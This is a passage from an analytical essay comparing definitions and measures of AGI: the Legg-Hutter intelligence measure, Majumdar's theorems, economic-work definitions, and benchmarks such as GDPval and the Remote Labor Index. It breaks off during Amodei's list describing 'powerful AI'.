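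A better test is whether the harness supplies knowledge about the games. Retained reasoning and compaction contain no such knowledge, and they help with other kinds of long tasks. They do a job that memory does for people, so it makes sense to count them as part of the system. A harness with strategies for particular games contains knowledge that the system was supposed to acquire, which defeats the purpose of Chollet's definition.

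General tools such as a code interpreter are harder to classify. In another harness, PRO-LONG, Astra could write and run programs. For a maze game, it built a route-finder, a combat solver and a model of the moving guards. Astra wrote these programs itself, but the people in the comparison had no code interpreter. ARC Prize therefore treats the result as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

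TNW is stricter, arguing that an assembled system scored 99.9 per cent, while the product on sale is a model. But TNW also says that any developer can use the adapter's features, so customers can assemble much the same system. The distinction between system and model matters more for harnesses that only their makers have tested. Strands Agents, for example, reports a score of 99.95 per cent for Claude Opus 5 with its own harness, compared with an official 30.16 per cent. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) separates runs like these, on public games with unlimited resources and no standard verification, from competition entries that must play hidden games offline on a single processor within nine hours.

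If the harness counts as part of the system, it has to stay the same across tasks. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) makes a similar point about models. It does not treat a mathematical proof as evidence of what Astra can do, because OpenAI attributes the proof to a more capable internal model. Similarly, if a model needs different harnesses to play games, write software and remember clients, and a person has to choose the harness for each task, the three successes belong to three different systems.

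## Abilities that differ in kind from human ones

Some abilities differ in kind because only people or only machines have them, and the other side has no close counterpart. These abilities can't be functionally reproduced, since that requires a job that people and machines both do. A machine with LiDAR measures its distance from thousands of surrounding points by timing laser pulses, and people have no similar sense. People repeat a phone number under their breath so that they don't forget it before dialling, but a language model with the number in its context window doesn't need to.

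Whether a machine's ability differs in kind from a human's depends partly on how the task is described. A person with good eyesight and a robot with LiDAR can both judge how far away a wall is, but only the robot can map a dark warehouse to within a few centimetres without extra equipment.

Burnell and colleagues give two more examples of machine abilities without a close human equivalent: taking in text without seeing it, and producing an image directly. An illustrator may imagine a whole scene but still has to draw it by hand. Burnell and colleagues expect AI systems to develop other abilities that don't fit the framework's ten faculties, and they leave the question of how to include them to later versions.

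### Reading without seeing

People read text by sight or, with braille, by touch. A language model receives text as tokens and converts each one into a list of numbers. It doesn't have to pick out letters and words from an image, so in that respect its task is easier than a human reader's. But the conversion loses information. If "unhappily" arrives as two or three tokens, the model doesn't receive its nine letters separately. Burnell and colleagues cite models' trouble with spelling, and the way small changes to a text can disrupt their performance, as signs of this loss.

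One proposed rule is that an AGI should understand a text at least as well as a person who saw it on a page. Suppose a lease contains the misprint "the tenant shall mot sublet". A human reader would notice the error and still understand the clause. A machine that took the clause as permission to sublet would fail to meet this rule, even if it could read a thousand leases in the time a lawyer takes to read one.

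Mach performance on text can be compared with human performance because people and machines both end up with an understanding of what the text means. The comparison fails for mapping a dark warehouse because there is no unaided human score to match.

There is also no human score for running many identical copies of oneself. A company could set 1,000 copies of a model to translate 1,000 documents at once, while a human translator has to do them one at a time. Copies add much less when a task is hard because it requires judgement. If five doctors each diagnose 80 per cent of cases correctly and make their mistakes independently, a majority vote is right about 94 per cent of the time, but five equally accurate copies of a model that all make the same mistakes are still right only 80 per cent of the time. A definition that counts copying as an ability should therefore treat it as extra capacity,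 not as better performance on each task.

### Three ways to count the differences

A definition of AGI can require the full list of human abilities and ignore anything else the machine can do. Alternatively, it can let the machine's extra abilities offset its weaknesses, or require only the abilities that people and machines share.

Suppose a definition lists ten human abilities, each worth 10 points, with a pass mark of 85 per cent. Machines A and B both lack two of the ten, smell and touch. Machine A is fairly good at the other eight and also has LiDAR and direct image generation, worth up to 10 points each if the definition counts them. Machine B is better than A at the eight but has no extra abilities.

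| | Machine A | Machine B |
|---|---|---|
| Eight shared abilities | 66 of 80 | 76 of 80 |
| Smell and touch | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| LiDAR and image generation | 20 | 0 |
| Verdict if extra abilities are ignored | 66%, fails | 76%, fails |
| Verdict if extra abilities offset weaknesses | 86%, passes | 76%, fails |
| Verdict if only shared abilities count | 82.5%, fails | 95%, passes |

Offsetting is the hardest of these rules to defend. The list of things people can't do has no natural limit, so a developer could add radio reception or X-ray vision and collect another 10 points for each. The added abilities also don't fix the weakness that their points offset. A laser scanner, for example, doesn't help a machine that reasons badly. Burnell and colleagues hold that a machine lagging on any one faculty can't match human generality, which rules out offsetting.

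Counting only the abilities a machine shares with people has a different flaw. A pocket calculator shares only arithmetic and would score 100 per cent. Whoever drafts the definition therefore has to fix the list of required abilities in advance instead of shortening it to suit each machine.

Ignoring the extra abilities avoids both problems, but a machine can then fail for lacking something it doesn't need. Burnell and colleagues accept that a system may not need every sense to behave intelligently, though they think smell, touch and a sense of temperature could be very useful for cooking. Someone who wants to know whether machines can do legal work can leave smell off the list, unlike someone interested in cooking. For most purposes, a fixed list of shared abilities, with reasons for each omission, seems the best of these choices.

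### Measuring intelligence without people

Another approach is to stop using people as the standard. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) wanted a measure that would apply to humans, dogs, flies, robots and chatbots. An IQ score would be unsuitable because it ranks a person within a group. If machines were ranked this way, some might be many orders of magnitude better than others, and the ranking would shift whenever the technology improved.

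They define intelligence informally as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that chooses actions, and an environment is anything that responds to them with observations and rewards. They use rewards because a tester can't assume that the agent understands instructions, just as an animal trainer can't explain a task to a rat. The formal version is

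Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), added up over every environment μ in E

- Υ (the Greek letter upsilon) is the universal intelligence of the agent.
- π is the agent, represented as a rule for choosing its next action from everything that has happened so far.
- μ is one environment, such as a game or a maze.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
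- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The program runs on a chosen "reference machine", an idealised computer that can run any program.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment, which halves with each extra bit.

The weights have to be unequal because there are infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers, but then gives 58. Intelligence tests count 10 as correct, so they already reward a preference for simplicity.

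An environment's complexity doesn't determine its difficulty. Legg and Hutter describe a very complex environment that gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does. Even an agent that did nothing would succeed in it, but the environment has a low weight because it is complex.

A toy example with two environments shows how the formula works. In the first environment, the agent must press whichever button lights up. The shortest description of this environment takes 2 bits, so its weight is 1/4. The second environment is a maze whose shortest description takes 5 bits, so its weight is 1/32. Agent A has an expected reward of 1 in the button environment and 0 in the maze, while Agent B has 0.8 and 0.9.

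- Agent A scores 1/4 × 1 + 1/32 × 0 = 0.25.
- Agent B scores 1/4 × 0.8 + 1/32 × 0.9 = about 0.23.

Agent A wins although it can do only one thing. An example with so few environments proves little, but the full measure also heavily favours simple environments. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects that an agent's score depends almost entirely on environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less, even though almost all environments are more complex than that.

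### The choice of reference machine

Testers can only approximate the score, because calculating it exactly would require finding the shortest program for each environment. To do that, they would have to know which shorter programs eventually produce the right output and which run forever, and no general method can determine that.

The choice of reference machine causes a deeper problem, because a description that is short in one machine's programming language may be long in another's. Legg and Hutter point out that switching machines changes every program's length by at most a fixed amount, because one machine can run a program that imitates the other. They expect this amount to be small for reasonable machines. But the weights depend exponentially on length, so even a few bits matter. If another reference machine described the maze in 2 bits and the buttons in 5, agent A would score about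 0.03 and agent B 0.25, which reverses the ranking.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove that for any agent a computer can run, some reference machine gives it almost the highest possible score on the Legg-Hutter intelligence measure. Even an agent that does nothing can score this high, if the machine gives most of the weight to an environment where any agent that acts gets no further reward. Conversely, AIXI, the theoretical agent designed to get the top score, can score close to zero on an unfavourable machine. They conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective".

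The machines in these proofs are contrived, and Leike and Hutter call them unnatural. Defining a natural machine is difficult. One proposal is to allow only machines that a standard machine can imitate with a short program, but then someone has to choose the standard machine.

A practical reply is to pick a simple machine and see whether the results make sense. Legg and Joel Veness did this in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), using randomly sampled programs in BF, a very small programming language. Agents they expected to be more intelligent scored higher, and minor changes to the language made little difference. They acknowledge that this is only one data point, but are somewhat encouraged that it was the first machine they tried. The result suggests that the measure can rank simple learning programs sensibly, but it doesn't show that two reasonable testers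 would agree about systems with very different strengths.

The measure also doesn't account for how an agent gets its results or how much computation it uses. In Leike and Hutter's version, where later rewards count for less, an agent can score well by storing AIXI's early moves in a table, much as Block's machine stores conversations. Fletcher and Khan (2026), in *Pathways to AGI*, add that the measure leaves out the conditions a real system would have to operate under.

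Other definitions drop the human standard but keep a limit on resources. *What is Meant by AGI?* (Xu, 2024) defines AGI as a computer that can adapt to an open environment with limited computing resources and that satisfies certain principles. In an open environment, the future may not resemble the past and nobody has listed the problems in advance. Xu leaves the principles unspecified because researchers disagree about them. By this definition, a typical machine-learning system shows intelligence during training but not during later testing, when it has stopped learning. Xu's definition requires learning but doesn't specify how well or how quickly the machine must adapt, and Legg and Hutter's scale has no pass mark, so both need an added threshold before anyone can use them to judge whether AGI has arrived.

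### AGI relative to a set of tasks

Choosing a reference machine means deciding how much each environment counts. Majumdar argues that every definition of AGI involves a similar choice, and tries to prove the consequences. He treats AGI as a relation between a machine, a family of tasks, the frequency of each task, a measure of performance and a limit on resources such as computing power and time.

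The machine must satisfy nine conditions. It has to perform well across the tasks, adapt to new ones, benefit from earlier experience, handle combinations of tasks and cope with small changes to them. It also has to pursue goals on its own, use tools well, judge its chances of success accurately and obey constraints. Most of these conditions allow some failures. To perform well across the tasks, for example, the machine must reach a set standard on at least a share 1 − δ of tasks drawn at random, where δ is the allowed failure rate.

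Majumdar's first theorem is that the same machine can be an AGI under one mix of tasks and not under another. The proof compares a world containing only a task the machine does well with a world containing only a task it does badly. A world with a single task is an odd setting for testing breadth, but the conclusion is sound. The accountant and the nurse are a more realistic example, since the same machine could do 95 per cent of one job and 30 per cent of the other.

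The paper also claims that "arbitrarily small" changes in the mix of tasks can stop a machine from being an AGI. The proof doesn't establish this in general, because it requires a change larger than the allowed failure rate. Suppose the definition allows a machine to fail 10 per cent of tasks and the machine fails 2 per cent. Someone would have to replace about 8 per cent of the tasks with ones it can't do before it stopped being an AGI. A tiny change would be enough only if the machine were already at the limit.

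A theorem about robustness has a similar fault, because it holds only if the robustness condition allows no failures. According to the theorem, a machine fails the condition if any change to the tasks makes its performance drop too far. But the condition allows some failures, so a machine whose performance dropped too far on 1 per cent of altered tasks would still meet a 5 per cent allowance.

The paper's result on transfer also supports less than Majumdar claims. For a machine that has learned from n practice tasks, the expected gap between its average score on those tasks and on new ones is at most √(2I/n), where I is the amount of information the trained machine carries about the practice tasks. Majumdar concludes that good practice scores are unreliable evidence of broad ability when I is small, but the formula implies the opposite, since a smaller I lowers the limit on the gap.

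Majumdar claims that no program can correctly decide, for every possible machine, whether that machine is an AGI. The claim is based on Rice's theorem, a 1953 result that no program can correctly determine a non-trivial fact about the behaviour of every program from its code. Majumdar assumes that some machines in the class are AGIs and some aren't. He also applies the theorem, which concerns programs that may run forever, to machines with fixed budgets, and it isn't clear that this step is valid.

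At most, the result rules out a perfect certifier for all machines; it doesn't rule out a useful test of a particular machine. If a machine succeeded on all 300 tasks drawn at random from an agreed mix, testers could be about 95 per cent confident that it failed on fewer than 1 per cent of such tasks. Majumdar infers that an AI can't safely rely on certifying its own generality before it designs a successor. That is right if certification means proof in every case, but engineers routinely release software based on tests.

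For practical definitions, the proofs are mainly a further reason to specify the tasks, their weights and the resources. Majumdar calls forecasts of when AGI will arrive "category errors" if they leave these out. The objection does not apply to a forecast that names a published set of tasks and a pass mark.

### Whether human intelligence is general

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and former head of AI research at Meta, rejects the term AGI because he thinks human intelligence isn't general. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026), which LeCun co-wrote, argues that people define generality by what humans can do and then cite humans as proof that it exists.

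Like Majumdar, Goldfeder and colleagues think people are adapted to a narrow range of tasks. Their main example is chess. Magnus Carlsen, whom many consider the best player ever, loses to programs that are no longer hard to write. On this view, he is good at chess only by human standards, and humans are bad at it. People also can't echolocate as well as some animals. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that people feel general only because they can't perceive what they are missing.

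Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had already replied to LeCun's earlier remarks on a podcast. The Decoder reported in *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* that Hassabis accused him of confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepted that any finite system must specialise to some extent, but argued that the human brain is approximately a Turing machine, so in theory it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. He also thought it more remarkable that people had invented chess than that they played it imperfectly.

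Goldfeder and colleagues answer that it doesn't matter what a brain could learn with unlimited time and memory, because real people have little of either and can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. This is a good answer to the Turing-machine argument, under which an ordinary laptop with enough memory and the right program would also be general.

A better reply is that generality comes in degrees. Legg and Hutter note that if someone changed the rules of chess, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue, the computer that beat him in 1997, would be useless until people reprogrammed it. Kasparov is more general than Deep Blue even though neither can do everything. The fraction of all possible problems that people can solve is also a poor guide to their generality, because most possible problems have no pattern to learn and nobody would want them solved.

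The same point weakens the paper's use of the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no learning method beats any other when performance is averaged equally over every possible problem. Goldfeder and colleagues use the theorem to dismiss Legg and Hutter's definition as unachievable. But Legg and Hutter don't weight problems equally, and their formula ranks agents without requiring any to master every environment.

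Goldfeder and colleagues propose replacing AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", a system that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do and can also adapt to useful tasks outside the human domain. They would measure it by how quickly it learns, which makes their definition close to Chollet's. Unlike most definitions of AGI, theirs requires abilities that people lack. It still relies on a human standard, however, because the system must also be able to outperform people at everything they do. The requirement for useful non-human tasks is incomplete, since they don't specify what counts as useful.

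## Economic work and the abilities it does not need

Goldfeder and colleagues leave open what makes a task useful. Several other definitions of AGI count a task as useful if employers or customers pay someone to do it. These definitions exclude many human abilities without listing them, because a machine needs an ability only if some job depends on it.

### From the employment test to HLMI

Nils Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research, suggested in 2005 replacing the Turing test with an "employment test". Foresight Institute's *Robo Habilis* quotes his requirement that "AI programs must be able to perform the jobs ordinarily performed by humans". He proposed measuring progress by the fraction of those jobs that machines could do, so the test can work as a scale as well as a threshold.

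Nilsson meant both office and manual jobs. A list in his lecture slides includes receptionist, financial examiner, computer programmer, housekeeping cleaner and roofer's helper. In *The Future of Work*, he described the goal of his research as automating all the tasks that people can perform, "cognitive as well as physical".

MIRI points out that he later relaxed the test. Because many jobs will disappear, as making buggy whips did, he no longer required machines to have taken them over, only that people had "the capability to automate them".

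The economist Erik Brynjolfsson (2022) quotes another of Nilsson's claims, that if AI reached human level, machines could take over "most of the tasks that humans perform for pay". The employment test relies on the converse, that if machines can do most paid work, AI has reached human level. The converse is easier to doubt, because a large collection of special-purpose machines might do the same work.

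OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The systems must therefore be highly autonomous and do better than people, not just equal them. The definition doesn't specify which humans, but it presumably means people who do each job for a living. It also doesn't specify whether "most" is measured by tasks, hours or wages. It doesn't exclude physical work, so a system that did every desk job would qualify only if desk jobs made up most of the economy's valuable work. OpenAI has since given the term less prominence. According to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), the principles that chief executive Sam Altman published in 2026 deal increasingly with the present.

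*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) asked AI researchers when they expected two milestones. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Full automation of labour exists when the same is true of every occupation. Respondents expected full automation about 70 years later than HLMI, although the two definitions sound almost identical because occupations consist of tasks.

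An earlier survey, reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), used HLMI to mean "human-level machine intelligence" and set a lower threshold. The survey took its tasks from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations and their tasks.

| Definition | Work that machines must be able to do | Standard | Work left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment test, 2005 | Jobs that people ordinarily do | Able to do the job | None stated |
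| OpenAI Charter, 2018 | Most economically valuable work | Better than humans, with high autonomy | An unnamed minority |
| Human-level machine intelligence, 2019 survey | More than 90 per cent of the tasks in O*NET | Better than the median person paid for the task in 2019 | Tasks that law or culture reserves for people, and up to a tenth of the rest |
| High-level machine intelligence, 2023 survey | Every task | Better and cheaper than human workers, without help | Any advantage that comes from being human |
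| Full automation of labour, 2023 survey | Every occupation | Better and cheaper than human workers, without help | Any advantage that comes from being human |

The definitions in the 2023 survey include the instruction to "think feasibility, not adoption", so work counts as automatable once machines could do it, even if every firm still employs people to do it. *AGI and the Limits of Value Production* (Song, 2026) builds an economic model around the same distinction. As costs fall, the share of tasks that firms hand over to machines rises towards an upper limit, which is the share that machines could do. If machines could do 60 of every 100 tasks but firms had handed over only 15, a definition based on feasibility would count all 60 as automatable, even though employment statistics would reflect only the 15 handed over.

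Feasibility is closer to what people usually mean by a machine's ability, but it is harder to check. Full automation is defined by whether machines "could be built" to do each job, so the definition can be met before anyone builds them. This works much better for forecasting technology than for announcing that AGI has arrived, because the machines might not exist.

Under the same two definitions, respondents should ignore any aspect of the work for which being human is intrinsically an advantage, such as being accepted as a jury member. This clause covers only acceptance, so a machine would still have to weigh the evidence better than a juror does. The 2019 wording instead excludes the whole task.

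Jury service is an easy case because the law decides who may serve, but therapy is harder. If patients do better with a human therapist, researchers could repeat the comparison without letting patients know whether they were writing to a person or a machine. If the difference disappeared, it came from knowing that the therapist was human, and the clause would exclude it. If the difference remained, the machine would be a worse therapist. Without a check like this, a developer could use the clause to excuse almost any failure in work with people.

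None of the survey definitions requires a single machine to do all the work, and the 2019 wording explicitly refers to what machines can do "collectively". A thousand specialised programs could do 90 per cent of O*NET's tasks without any of them being general. But a collection that could do literally every task would be general as a whole, even if no single program in it was, because those tasks include the engineer's task of building a machine for a new job.

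### One hundred hours of work

An invented example shows how much the exclusions matter. Of 100 hours of work, 40 are physical, 10 depend on the worker being human and 50 are cognitive. A machine that can do 46 of the cognitive hours and nothing else can do 46% of all the work but 92% of the cognitive work.

| Hours counted | Calculation | Share the machine can do |
|---|---|---|
| All work | 46 of 100 | 46% |
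| Without the hours that depend on being human | 46 of 90 | 51% |
| Without the physical hours | 46 of 60 | 77% |
| Without either group | 46 of 50 | 92% |

If "most" means more than half of all hours, the machine narrowly fails the Charter's definition. It passes if we leave out the 10 hours that depend on being human, even though its abilities haven't changed. It would pass a 90 per cent threshold only if we left out both groups of hours. It would fail HLMI in every row, because HLMI requires every task and the machine can't do 4 of the hours of cognitive work.

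The Charter refers to "valuable" work, so someone might count wages instead of hours. If the physical hours pay $20 each, the hours that depend on being human $30 and the cognitive hours $50, the 100 hours cost $3,600. The machine can do $2,300 worth, or 64 per cent, so it now passes without any work being excluded. Counting by wages gives the most weight to well-paid work, which in this example is the work the machine does best.

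The four missing cognitive hours could be the ones in which the worker finds out what a client wants and decides whether the result is good enough. An employer would then still need a person for every project, and the 92 per cent figure would greatly overstate how much work the machine could do alone.

### Which abilities the work requires

A call-centre worker has to sound patient with an angry customer, whether or not she feels patient. Burnell and colleagues include expressing emotion through the rhythm and tone of a voice among the abilities that testers should measure. A system could have this ability without feeling anything. Feelings also help people do their jobs, as when unease makes an auditor recheck an invoice, but a machine might detect the odd invoice in another way. Some customers want a person who really cares about them, and that part of the job belongs with the hours of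 work that depend on being human.

Smell is irrelevant to nearly all desk work. It matters to a cook, and Burnell and colleagues think it could be useful in manufacturing too. Even there, an instrument such as a gas detector may be enough, without a general ability to recognise smells.

Autobiographical memory, or memory of one's own life, also seems mostly unnecessary for work. An accountant needs to remember last year's argument with the tax office, but not her first day at school. Burnell and colleagues define episodic memory as keeping track of specific events, including their order and where things were. Work often requires this kind of record, but not a life story that connects the events. Notes and transcripts can partly supply the record.

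A machine that knows more tax law than a trainee will learn in years still has to learn on the job, because every workplace has its own software, clients and unwritten rules, and these change. Burnell and colleagues note that many current systems learn only during training or from their context window, and argue that robust behaviour requires them to keep learning and to retain what they learn.

Suppose a firm changes its rule for approving expenses. A system that keeps applying the old rule has failed to learn the new one. If it applies the new rule for a week and then goes back to the old one, it has failed to remember. A colleague could explain the rules again before each task, but at 20 minutes a task and 10 tasks a week, this would take her more than three hours a week, and someone would have to know which rules the system had missed.

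Social understanding can also matter in jobs such as programming or accounting, where it is especially easy to leave out. For example, a manager who asks an accountant for "a quick look at the figures" on the morning of a board meeting may want reassurance, a list of awkward questions or a reason to postpone. An accountant who can't tell which will often produce the wrong document, however accurate it is. Burnell and colleagues expect that a system with poor social understanding would struggle in complex dealings with people, and that a system unable to plan would struggle with long tasks.

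There are good theoretical reasons to think that each of their ten faculties matters for practical work, but they concede that this link still needs evidence and call for empirical studies. Without those studies, nobody can use a weak score in social cognition to calculate how many hours of work the machine can't do.

O*NET rates how important various abilities are in each occupation, which allows a rough check on leaving an ability out of a definition. The drafter could add up the working hours in all the occupations that depend on that ability. If they made up 2% of all working hours, leaving the ability out could change the result by at most 2 percentage points. The drafter would need a very good reason to leave it out if the share were 60%.

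However, the ratings describe how people do each job. A machine may do the same work by a different mechanism, so a high rating doesn't show that it needs the ability. A low rating may be misleading too. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, writing for the OECD, warns that designers of tests meant to tell people apart take for granted the basic features of intelligence that all people share. Occupational ratings could have the same fault. For example, few employers would think to list remembering the previous day's events as a requirement for a bookkeeper, because every applicant can do it.

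### GDPval

Testing machines on finished pieces of work avoids having to decide which abilities the work needs. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) did this for OpenAI in *GDPval*. They chose 44 predominantly digital occupations with the largest total wages from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5 per cent of US gross domestic product. Workers in these occupations together earn about $3 trillion a year.

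A language model classified each of an occupation's tasks in O*NET as digital or not, and the tasks were then weighted by relevance, importance and frequency. An occupation counted as digital if at least 60 per cent of its weighted tasks were digital. Up to 40 per cent of a "digital" job could therefore be work that the benchmark doesn't cover.

Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, 30 for each occupation. Each task is a request, often with reference files, for a product such as a report, spreadsheet or design. Each takes an expert about seven hours on average. For a public set of 220 tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared the products of people and models without being told which was which.

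Claude Opus 4.1 did best of the seven models in the first round. Graders rated its work as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6 per cent of comparisons. In later results the best model reached roughly 74 per cent. Ties count in the model's favour, so a model that is only as good as the professionals can score above 50 per cent. If they tied in a fifth of comparisons and each won two-fifths, the model would score 60 per cent. The grading is also partly a matter of taste, since human experts agreed with each other only 71 per cent of the time.

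Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* uses the same tasks but compares models with one another. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with an Elo rating, as used in chess, of 1,866, on a scale that sets DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 1,600. Under the usual Elo formula, that 266-point gap means graders should prefer Claude Opus 5.5 about 82 per cent of the time. Two other models are within 10 points of first place, well inside the margin of error of about 26. The ratings are useful for choosing a model, but they cannot show that a model outperforms humans, because no human has been rated.

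GDPval also leaves out much of the work in which learning and social understanding matter. Patwardhan and colleagues exclude physical tasks, communication between people and tasks that rely heavily on tacit knowledge (know-how that people rarely write down). Each request supplies the full context, whereas workers often have to find out what the task is. When the researchers gave a model less context, its performance fell. The 44 occupations include social workers, but a machine can score well on their written work without being able to talk to a frightened family.

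### The Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index measures whether a client would accept the machine's work. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* for the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, it contains 240 freelance projects in 23 fields, such as architecture, animation, game development and data analysis. The projects represent more than 6,000 hours of professional work worth over $140,000. Scale AI says it chose freelance projects because they give the clearest view of what AI agents can do on their own.

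Human evaluators compare each result with a professional's work on the same brief, and the automation rate is the share of projects on which the machine's work is at least as good. The best agent scored 2.5 per cent when the index appeared in October 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports later scores of 15.8 per cent for Claude Fable 5, 8.3 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3 for GPT-5.5, so the best result rose from about 6 projects to 38. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* and Clark's *Import AI 464* (2026) both give Fable 5 a slightly higher score of 16.1 per cent, which Clark dates to July 2026.

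Better harnesses may explain part of the rise. In the later tests, agents had up to 24 hours for each project, a desktop with more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent that gave criticism until it approved the work or the budget ran out. The Center for AI Safety found that the critic improved results. It also acknowledges that none of the three Fable 5 examples it displays (a ring design, an advertisement and a bathroom plan) would be acceptable as finished work.

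One of its examples shows why people still do the grading. GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, made with an image generator, but the 3D model it was supposed to show was crude and misshapen. A grader had to open the 3D file to find this out. An automated judge that the Center for AI Safety had calibrated on earlier models gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9 per cent, nearly three times the score from human graders.

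Scale AI puts the median project at about 11.5 hours and $200, but the totals imply averages of about 25 hours and $600, so a few large projects account for much of the work. The automation rate counts every project equally. Weighting projects by size would probably change the rate less than these figures suggest, because models succeeded at least as often on projects that had taken people longer. For example, the models could not transcribe music, which a professional can do quickly, but they took only minutes to finish some digital art and coding projects that would have taken a person hours.

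GDPval and the Remote Labor Index both test AI systems on valuable work that people do at a computer. In late 2025 the best model matched or beat professionals on nearly half of GDPval's tasks, while the best agent did so on one in 40 projects in the Remote Labor Index. Differences in the tasks and in the tools available to the models must account for much of the gap. Anyone who used "most economically valuable work" as a threshold could therefore have judged the AI systems of that time to be close to it or far from it, depending on the test.

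A high score on either benchmark would still not show that machines could do whole jobs. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect progress on such benchmarks to go along with practical usefulness, but they point out that the tasks are well defined and largely self-contained. For example, a freelancer receives a brief after the client has decided what to buy, so the task does not test the ability to make that decision.

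### When the work itself changes

Togelius (2024) objects in *On the "economic definition" of AGI* that the work such definitions depend on will change. Once machines do a job better than people, the job loses much of its economic value and people find other work. A thousand years ago, most people worked in farming and could not have imagined a management consultant or a software developer. Togelius finds it preposterous to claim that a technology will be better than people at the work people invent in response to it.

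He also notes that a language model would have had little economic use in the distant past, even with a computer and a battery to run it. It couldn't sow fields or milk cows, and the economy had room for only a few advisers. On this view, a definition based on economic work applies only to a particular time and culture.

One reply is to fix the list of work in advance. The 2019 survey used the tasks in O*NET and compared machines with the people who did those tasks in 2019, so new professions can't change the target. But if someone had drawn up such a list in a country where farming took 75 of every 100 working hours, driverless tractors, harvesters and milking machines might eventually have done 70 of those hours. They would have met a threshold of "most economically valuable work" without being able to write a letter.

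Those machines would not have done the work the way people did, either. A combine harvester cuts and threshes grain in a single pass, without swinging a scythe or a flail. Davis points out that a new technology often transforms a whole process instead of taking over the human part of it. Measuring machines against human abilities may therefore be a poor way to predict their usefulness.

A better definition would combine a fixed list with a requirement that the machine can learn new jobs about as quickly and cheaply as people can. This would exclude special-purpose machines and also answer Togelius's argument from history. Farm workers could move into factories and offices partly because tractors couldn't do those jobs, whereas a machine that learned as easily as people could do the new jobs too. Whether anyone will build such a machine is an open question, and past automation is weak evidence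 either way because none of the earlier machines could learn like this.

People might keep some jobs even if machines outperform them. Clark frames the economic question as AI capabilities expanding against human comparative advantage, which is the work for which people give up the least other work. Suppose a machine can write 10 reports or 4 care plans in an hour, and a person can write one of either. In the time it takes to write a care plan, the machine could write two and a half reports, but the person could write only one. If machine time is scarce, it makes sense to leave the care plans to the person, although the machine is better at both. Continued employment would therefore not prove that machines had failed to outperform people. In Song's model, the amount of human work falls only if firms automate tasks faster than new kinds of work appear.

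### Specialists and unpaid work

A definition of AGI based on the whole economy, like other definitions that no human meets, faces the objection that no individual can do most jobs. MIRI considers a version of the employment test that lists important jobs and sets a vocational exam for each, such as the written and driving tests for a commercial driver's licence. It doubts that any person could pass them all, but argues that many unusually able people could pass nearly all of them if they had a lifetime to train for each, and that an AGI should be able to train much faster.

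That reply is about what a machine can learn, while the definitions in the Charter and the surveys are about what machines can do. A simpler answer for those definitions is that employers don't expect one person to do every job either. They hire a driver to drive and a lawyer to draft contracts, so replacing these workers with machines requires matching each of them at their own job. The objection therefore doesn't make these definitions less useful for studying employment.

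Unpaid work is a more serious omission. Two parents who each look after their own children add nothing to a count of paid hours. If they paid each other to look after each other's children, all those hours would count, although neither the work nor any machine would have changed. The Charter's "economically valuable" could include unpaid care, but Nilsson wrote of tasks that people perform "for pay", and the 2019 survey uses only tasks from current occupations.

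A full list of paid tasks already includes much of what people do at home, because nannies, cooks and cleaners have occupations of their own. But weighting those tasks by paid hours gives them too little weight, because people do far more cooking and child care than the paid hours suggest. If 50 hours of housework and care are added to the earlier 100 hours, and the machine can do 5 of the added hours, perhaps by planning meals and ordering the shopping, its share of all work falls from 46 per cent to 34 per cent.

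## Conditions on autonomy, cost, speed and reliability

A condition keeps a task in the definition but restricts how the machine may do it. Suppose a machine has to translate at least 90 of 100 contracts correctly. It translates 93 correctly when a lawyer answers its questions, but only 70 when it works alone. An exclusion might remove the 25 contracts with handwritten amendments, leaving 75 to translate. A condition that the machine must work alone keeps all 100, and the machine fails because 23 of its successes no longer count.

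Adding a condition to a definition can only make it harder to meet, because any machine that meets the definition with the condition would also meet it without the condition. An exclusion can also make a definition easier to meet.

### Amodei's list and Aguirre's three requirements

Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. He dislikes the term AGI, so in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay from 2024, he describes "powerful AI" instead. Such a system:

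- is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, such as biology, programming and writing;
- uses everything available to a person working remotely, including video, a mouse and keyboard, and the internet, with more skill than the most capable people;
- takes on tasks lasting hours, days or weeks and finishes them alone, asking for clarification when necessary;
- has no body, but can control existing tools, robots and laboratory equipment through a computer;
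- absorbs information and acts at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed;
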